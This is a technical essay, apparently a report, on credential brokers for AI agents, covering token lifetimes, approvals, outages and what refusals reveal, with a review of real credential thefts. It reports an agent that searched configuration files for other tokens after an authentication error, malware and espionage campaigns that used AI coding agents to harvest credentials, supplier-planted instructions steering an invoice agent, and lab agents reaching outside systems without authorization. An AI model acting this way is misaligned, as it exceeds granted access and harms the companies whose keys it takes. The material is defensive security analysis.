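
If 1,000 agents run continuously and each needs one token at a time, one-hour tokens mean 1,000 requests to the broker an hour. With 60-second tokens, the agents send 60,000 requests an hour, or about 17 a second. In CB4A, each request needs fresh attestation, a new envelope, a policy decision and several log entries.

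Short token lifetimes can interrupt work too. If the database takes 90 seconds to produce a report, the token expires before the report is ready. The report may still arrive if the database checks the token only at the start, but a download in several parts could fail halfway through.

If a ten-minute job needs the finance manager's approval and the broker treats each 60-second token as a new request, the manager could get ten prompts for one job. The broker should instead record one approval for the whole job, with a fixed scope, a maximum number of tokens and an end time.

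This makes each approval more important. Kodathala and colleagues' system lets a person approve similar requests in advance, within strict limits. They simulated an attacker who tries to reuse such an approval for a new recipient. When the approver read the main details, advance approval reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0%. When the approver sometimes approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also covered later requests.

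### When part of the broker is down

Hartman's broker issues nothing if the log, the policy decision point, the credential delivery point or the vault is unavailable. If it issued tokens without a policy decision, an attacker could get any credential by crashing the policy service. If it issued them without a log, investigators couldn't find out later who had received what.

Two failures have milder effects. If the approval service is down, automatic approvals continue and the broker refuses every request that needs a person's approval. If SPIRE is down, no new agent can start, but existing certificates remain valid. It is unclear how much this helps, because Hartman also requires fresh attestation for every new token.

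The drawback is that a full disk on the log server can stop every agent in the company, within about a minute if tokens last 60 seconds. If this happens at month-end, someone may paste a long-lived database key into the invoice agent's configuration file as a temporary fix and forget to remove it. Hartman rates this kind of pressure as a high-severity threat and admits that technology alone can't remove it.

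His alternative is an official emergency procedure. Two people must authorize it together. It bypasses the policy decision point but still writes to the log. The access expires after 30 minutes by default, and the company must review the incident afterwards.

The procedure needs more detail before anyone could rely on it. The delivery point accepts only decisions signed by the policy decision point, so something else would have to sign emergency decisions. The procedure also depends on the log, so it doesn't seem to cover a log failure. A company should settle both questions and rehearse the procedure before an outage.

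The invoice agent shouldn't need emergency access, because the clerk can open the invoices by hand. An agent that restores customers' databases has a stronger reason to need it, but giving the access to an engineer would usually be safer.

### What a refusal should reveal

The agent's language model uses the text of the broker's refusal to choose the next step. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Such an agent would learn exactly what to look for from a refusal that read "use payroll-export instead, which needs a manager's approval". An attacker would learn it too if the agent copied the message into a note that suppliers can see.

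The broker should give the same answer whether a credential doesn't exist or the agent isn't allowed to have it. Otherwise, an agent could work out what the vault contains by guessing names. The broker can still help with honest mistakes by describing the agent's own task, for example "this task covers October 2026 only". It should log the full reason with a reference number that an administrator can look up.

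When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent is told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or ends the process if no user is present. A broker could set similar limits on refusals. These limits matter more than the wording of the refusal, because an agent under an attacker's control may ignore any instructions.

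## Which recorded attacks would these checks have stopped?

Secrets vaults, which store a company's keys and release them to programs that prove their identity, are the systems most similar to an agent broker. Researchers have found flaws in two widely used vaults, HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur, that let an attacker log in as someone else. They have found similar flaws in Microsoft's login service and in the links that companies set up between GitHub and AWS. In other attacks, thieves stole credentials directly from developers' computers, build systems and software suppliers.

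Each case shows which check was missing and what a working one would probably have done. But the cases can't show how often the three checks would succeed, because researchers choose which products to examine and companies rarely publish attacks that failed. Few of the cases involve a broker built for agents, and none shows how such a broker would handle an agent that follows a hidden instruction.

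### When the requester can influence its own identity check

Vault and Conjur can both identify a program on Amazon's cloud without giving it a password. The program signs a request for the name attached to its credentials and sends it to the vault, which forwards it to Amazon and reads the name in the reply. This is safe only if the vault controls where the request goes, what the request is for and how the reply is interpreted.

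Wilhelm (2020), of Google's security research team Project Zero, found that Vault controlled only where the request was sent. It didn't check that it was an identity request, and it checked the reply's format only loosely. An attacker could use a different request to get a reply from Amazon containing text they chose, which Vault then accepted as proof of identity. The attacker needed to know the name of a privileged role but didn't need access to the victim's AWS account. The attack gave them a session token for that role, and with it access to the role's secrets.

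HashiCorp fixed the flaw in August 2020. Vault now forwards only identity requests, limits what else the caller can put in them, and checks the reply more strictly. Wilhelm still considered the method error-prone because it depends on details of Amazon's service that Amazon could change at any time. He explained that HashiCorp had chosen it because AWS had no straightforward way for a program to prove its identity to a service outside AWS. A SPIRE certificate avoids the problem because the broker checks the signature itself and forwards nothing.

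Five years later, the security company Cyata found a more serious version of this mistake in Conjur. Amazon runs its identity service in many regions, each with its own address. Conjur worked out the address from the caller's request and didn't check that that address belonged to Amazon, so the caller could choose the server that confirmed their identity and didn't need an AWS account.

Conjur also failed to check what kind of thing was logging in. It stored machines, users, groups and policies in one table and treated them alike, so the researchers could log in as a policy that owned other records. After several more steps, they could run their own code on the Conjur server. They assumed only that the company had turned on AWS login and followed the example in Conjur's documentation.

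An attacker with that much control doesn't need to request anything, so rules and baselines inside the same server wouldn't help. CB4A separates decisions from keys, which would limit some of these attacks, but not one on the credential delivery point. Hartman rates a break-in there as critical because the delivery point has to hold the real key in memory briefly while it mints a token. He says his preferred method can't remove this risk.

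Cyata reported the login flaw to CyberArk on 23 May 2025 and the full attack six days later. *Five new CVEs published for Cyberark Conjur OSS* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes CyberArk's notice of five flaws, which rates the login bypass as critical. CyberArk announced patches on 15 July and said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

One of the five had a different cause. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49831*, a misconfigured network device between Conjur and Amazon could let an attacker redirect the identity check to their own server. CyberArk believed very few installations were exposed.

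### Valid signatures that prove too little

Wilhelm also found a flaw in how Vault checked programs on Google's cloud. A company can tell Vault to release a secret only to virtual machines with certain properties, such as a particular project or region. Google signs a token describing each machine. But Vault used the same code to read another type of token, which the owner of a Google account signs and can fill with any claims they like.

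Vault checked the signature on both types, but not whether a machine's description came from Google. An attacker could therefore sign a description of one of the victim's machines and log in as that machine. A rule that also required a specific account name would have stopped the attacker, who couldn't fake the name of the account that signed the token. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2020-17* (2020) recommends the same August releases for this flaw.

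Cyata found nine more flaws in Vault in 2025. One affected companies that had configured Vault to trust a single certificate rather than everything a certificate authority had signed. When a program presented a certificate, Vault compared its public key with the one on file but took the program's name from the presented certificate. A program could therefore present a certificate with its own key and another program's name, and receive the other program's permissions.

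This flaw matters particularly for agents, because the attacker can start with a genuine agent and its key. If the invoice agent could read its own private key and run code, a supplier's hidden instruction might lead it to log in as the payroll agent. An agent that can never access its key couldn't do this.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-18* (2025) announced the fix on 1 August. According to Cyata, the flaw had existed for more than eight years, and for the first seven it allowed a full login bypass. HashiCorp fixed the AWS login again that October. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-30* (2025) describes a bypass, present since version 0.6.0, that could affect companies that used the same role name in several AWS accounts or a wildcard in the rule for that name.

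Two of Cyata's other findings concern the rules and the counters rather than identity. Vault forbids administrators to give anyone its most powerful policy, "root". But it checked the policy's name before converting it to standard form, so a variant spelling passed the check and then became "root". An administrator could use this to gain full control of Vault.

Vault's failed-login counter had a similar problem. When a company used a separate directory server to check passwords, Vault counted failed logins separately for each spelling of a user name, while most such servers treated them as the same user. Cyata calculated that an attacker could make about 10 billion guesses before running out of spellings. A broker that counts requests to detect harvesting could make the same mistake if one agent can appear under several names. It should count requests under the name on the registration entry,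 never under text that the agent supplies.

### A token from the wrong organization

Microsoft Entra ID, the login service behind Microsoft 365 and Azure, gives each organization its own separate section, called a tenant. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) describes using a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in other tenants, including their top administrators. He tried this only in tenants he had access to, but he believes it would have worked in almost every tenant in the world.

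Microsoft's own services use this type of token to act for users. An old interface, Azure AD Graph, accepted the token without properly checking which tenant it came from. The broker in the invoice example would make a similar mistake if it checked that a certificate authority had signed a certificate, but not that the authority was the company's own.

The request also contained no evidence of the user's authority. The part naming the user was unsigned, so anyone with a suitable token could enter any user's internal number there. In a token exchange under RFC 8693, the broker would have received the user's login token, but this request included nothing supplied by the user.

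A check on the sequence of requests would have had almost no data. Microsoft kept no log when it issued these tokens, and reading data through the old interface left no log in the victim's tenant. Changes usually did leave a log entry, which combined the administrator's user name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for that odd combination. Nobody could revoke a token during the 24 hours it was valid.

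He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. In August, Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. He says Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers had no practical way to confirm this, because their logs didn't record what anyone read.

### GitHub roles that accept any repository

A broker that doesn't check the subject of a GitHub token will accept jobs from strangers' repositories. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) tested how AWS customers handled this. Much like a broker, AWS checks GitHub's token and issues temporary credentials for a role, a named set of permissions. The customer has to write the rule about which repositories may use the role.

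Datadog searched public code and collected the names of more than 500 roles from over 275 AWS accounts. It then used an unrelated repository of its own to request credentials for each role. It received credentials for some of them but doesn't say how many, so the test can't show how common the mistake was. Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* describes the mistake as common. Datadog attributes the mistake to a lack of awareness and to unofficial online guides that left out the rule.

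One of the roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), whose administrators had written a rule with one condition for the subject and another for the audience, but had given both the same label. The configuration tool kept only the last condition with that label, so the version in use checked the audience but not the subject. The rule would have looked correct to anyone reviewing the source file. A more reliable test is to send the live system a request that should fail and confirm that it does.

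The role could read and change copies of private code repositories. GDS explained that these copies were backups, so malicious changes would have reached its applications only if staff had restored from them. GDS fixed the rule less than 26 hours after Datadog's report and found no sign of exploitation in its logs.

GDS also removed the role's permission to read the copies, which the job didn't need because it only wrote code to the backup. If the role had never had that permission, Datadog could still have obtained credentials but couldn't have used them to read the private code. An attacker could still have overwritten the backup, because the job needed write access.

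AWS has blocked the creation of roles with this flaw since June 2025, but Datadog Security Labs notes that roles created before then may still have it.

### Could the other checks limit a false login?

An attacker who used one of the Vault flaws to log in as a company's payroll agent would get whatever secrets Vault's policies allowed that agent. A broker with the business-logic tests described earlier would also require an open payroll task, a clerk's login token and a scope that fits the task. The attacker would have none of these at first, so the false login alone would get them much less.

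The protection these checks give depends on where they run and on the type of agent. In Conjur, the attacker could take over the server that applied the rules. An agent that runs every night without a user has no user's login token to present, and its task opens on schedule, so an impostor would only have to wait until the scheduled time.

Counting requests could then help catch an impostor who doesn't know what secrets the company has stored. That impostor would probably list the secrets and read many of them quickly, which are two of the eight signs of harvesting. But an impostor who wanted a single known password could take it in one ordinary-looking request. The job check can refuse that first request, so it is the more useful backup against a false login.

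### An attack that a correct identity check might have allowed

A group that Google calls UNC6426 attacked a company through the link between GitHub and AWS. The attack began when attackers added malicious code to nx, a package developers use to build software. According to Wiz, the code used an AI developer tool already installed on the victim's computer to search for credentials. The code found a GitHub token, which the group used to explore the company's GitHub account and extract more secrets from its build system.

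The group then used the link between the company's GitHub and AWS accounts to obtain temporary AWS credentials and create a new administrator role. It used that role to copy stored files and destroy data in live systems, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says the attackers went from a developer's machine to full control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours.

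The company's rule about repositories may have been sound. The attackers were already inside its GitHub account, so a job they started there could have had a token with the right issuer, audience, subject and expiry. That job would have passed an identity check, because the request would have come from the company's own build system.

A job check would have had a much better chance, because a build job may need to upload a new version of a website but rarely needs to create an administrator. If the company had forbidden the build role to create or change other roles, the group couldn't have taken this step. The group could still have misused anything the role could already access, so the job's ordinary permissions also had to be narrow.

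Creating an administrator should also have stood out from the build system's normal requests, because the system had not done it before and the scope was much wider. Whether this would have saved the data depends on how quickly someone acted. Microsoft's agent detections can take up to 48 hours to appear, which could have used up most of the 72 hours.

### Thefts that begin outside the broker

The first credential in the nx attack came from a developer's computer, not from a broker. If most thefts work this way, better checks on requests will prevent only some of them.

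The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 fits this pattern. A group known as TeamPCP put a credential stealer into LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. According to Hartman, it collected cloud credentials, keys to AI providers, database passwords, configuration files and keys for logging in to remote computers. It could take them from any machine that ran the infected releases, without sending a request that a broker could refuse.

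Hartman writes that the thieves took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. He cites sources for the compromise and the stealer but not for either figure, so both are best treated as unconfirmed. They also cover TeamPCP's whole campaign, not just the LiteLLM attack. They would mean about 600 kilobytes of compressed data per identity. A key or password rarely exceeds a few kilobytes, so much of that data was probably something else.

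In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through the npm package library. When a developer or build server installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials and posted them publicly. If it found a token for publishing npm packages, it used the token to infect other packages that the victim maintained.

A broker couldn't have stopped the search, but the npm library could have detected the next step, because one account suddenly published new versions of many packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and announced shorter-lived publishing tokens. It also encouraged developers to let their build service prove its identity instead of storing a token.

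In August 2025, thieves stole tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft, and used them to export data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The companies had given Drift access to these accounts so it could update their customer records. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys.

The stolen tokens were genuine and weren't tied to Drift's own machines. Proof of possession might have made them useless, but only if the thieves couldn't also copy the private keys from Drift's systems. A job check at Salesforce could have flagged a chat tool exporting support cases in bulk, and the large exports from unfamiliar networks were also warning signs. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

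Anthropic reported a different kind of credential harvesting in November 2025. A group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. The agent searched for credentials on the systems it reached, then tried them on other internal services. Anthropic closed the accounts involved and notified affected organizations.

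A victim's broker would have missed that search too. But if the internal services had accepted only the broker's tokens, a stolen password alone would have been of little use. Failed attempts on one service after another would also have been a strong sign of harvesting.

Laboratories' own agents also reached outside systems without authorization in 2026.

In all five thefts, the attackers took stored credentials, although in the espionage campaign they did so only after breaking in. This supports the idea that many thefts never reach a broker, but the evidence is weaker where the victim had no broker to bypass. The cases are better evidence about where companies leave their keys than about how well brokers work. A theft can also involve both stealing stored credentials and requesting new ones. In the nx attack, the group took a GitHub token from a computer and then requested AWS credentials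 in the usual way. A broker's checks could have made a difference at that second step.

### Closing the route around the broker

Hartman treats bypassing the broker as a high-severity threat and proposes three countermeasures borrowed from products that control employees' access to cloud services.

The first is to keep stored keys out of the agent's reach. In CB4A, only the credential delivery point may open the vault. The agent must have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read its secrets and no access to files that contain credentials. If the invoice agent runs on a clerk's computer, the protection has to cover other programs' configuration files too, because a stealer or an agent with a file-search tool can read them as easily as the agent's own.

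After the company moves the invoice database's key into the vault, it should replace the key at the database, so that any copy left in an old configuration file or log stops working. It should do the same for every key it moves.

If a broker kept the keys in its vault and issued 60-second tokens, a stealer like LiteLLM's could collect much less. It might find a token, but the token would probably expire before the thief could use it. Malware that stays on the machine could still request new tokens under the agent's account, and the broker's other checks would have to catch it. The broker would also become a tempting target because its vault would hold keys that were once spread across many machines. Malicious code in one of the delivery point's own software packages could compromise the broker, as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM.

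The second countermeasure is for the network to block direct calls from agents to services, since an agent under an attacker's control won't choose to use the broker. Hartman suggests using firewall rules, or changing the company's internal address system so that it sends an agent looking up a service to the broker's proxy.

These rules suit a proxy but conflict with minting, the method he recommends, because a firewall that blocked all direct calls would also block those with minted tokens. His third suggestion works better with minting. A small program next to the agent intercepts its outgoing calls and forwards only those with a token from the broker. The company could also have the invoice database accept only the broker's tokens, which would work even if an attacker got around the network rules.

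The third countermeasure is to compare the service's log with the broker's. For each service, the company looks for tokens that someone used but the broker never issued:

suspicious tokens = tokens used at the service − tokens issued by the broker

If the invoice database records calls with 83 different tokens in a day, but the broker issued only 80 for it, at least three tokens came from somewhere else. A call with the old long-lived key is even clearer evidence, because no program should still be using that key.

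This comparison requires an identifier for each token in both logs. Hartman proposes a unique token number only for a future format that services would have to adopt, and his sample log entry has no field for one. Until services adopt that format, the company would need to record an identifier from each service's own tokens or, less reliably, match calls by agent, service and time.

AWS already logs enough for a simple version of this, because it records the repository's name when a GitHub job obtains a role. Datadog Security Labs recommends searching these records for repositories that the company doesn't own, since any match strongly suggests that the role has the flaw. This search might have missed UNC6426, whose jobs could have come from the company's own repositories. To find those jobs, the company could check whether each AWS login matches a build that one of its developers started.

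Comparing logs reveals a bypass only after it has happened, and fails if the service keeps no log, as with reads through Microsoft's old interface. Canary credentials can give an earlier warning, because a stealer that copies every key it finds will also copy the decoys.

Hartman accepts that some risk remains on computers with broad network access and on shared development machines where programs aren't isolated from each other. The nx attack began on a developer's computer, and Shai-Hulud and the LiteLLM stealer could run on one too. Companies that let agents work on such machines should probably isolate them before spending much on baselines.

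The table shows what each check would probably have done in these cases if it had worked properly. "Identity" includes evidence of the user's authority.

| Case | What attackers got or could have got | Identity | Fit with the job | Run of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault's AWS login, 2020 | The secrets of a role they could name | Stops it | Limits it to open tasks | May reveal bulk reading |
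| Vault's Google login, 2020 | The secrets of a chosen machine | Stops it | Limits it to open tasks | May reveal bulk reading |
| Vault's certificate login, 2025 | Another program's permissions | Stops it | Limits it to open tasks | May reveal unusual requests |
| Conjur, 2025 | Control of the vault's server | Stops it at login | No help after the takeover | No help after the takeover |
| Microsoft Entra, 2025 | Any user's access in almost any tenant | Stops it | Could limit changes by services | Little help, because reads left no log |
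| UK government's GitHub role, 2023 | Private code, and the ability to change its backup | Stops it | Prevents reading but not overwriting | May reveal an unknown repository |
| UNC6426 and nx | Administrator access, stored files and destroyed data | Probably passes | Stops the new administrator role | May reveal it, if someone acts quickly |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Keys and passwords from infected machines | Bypassed | Bypassed | Canaries may reveal later use |
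| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Developers' tokens and control of their packages | Bypassed during the search | Little help, because publishing was the token's job | May reveal the burst of publishing |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Data from hundreds of Salesforce accounts | Helps only if the private keys are safe | Could block bulk exports | May reveal large exports |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Credentials and data from a few organizations | Could make stolen passwords useless | Could limit what stolen accounts reach | May reveal repeated failures |
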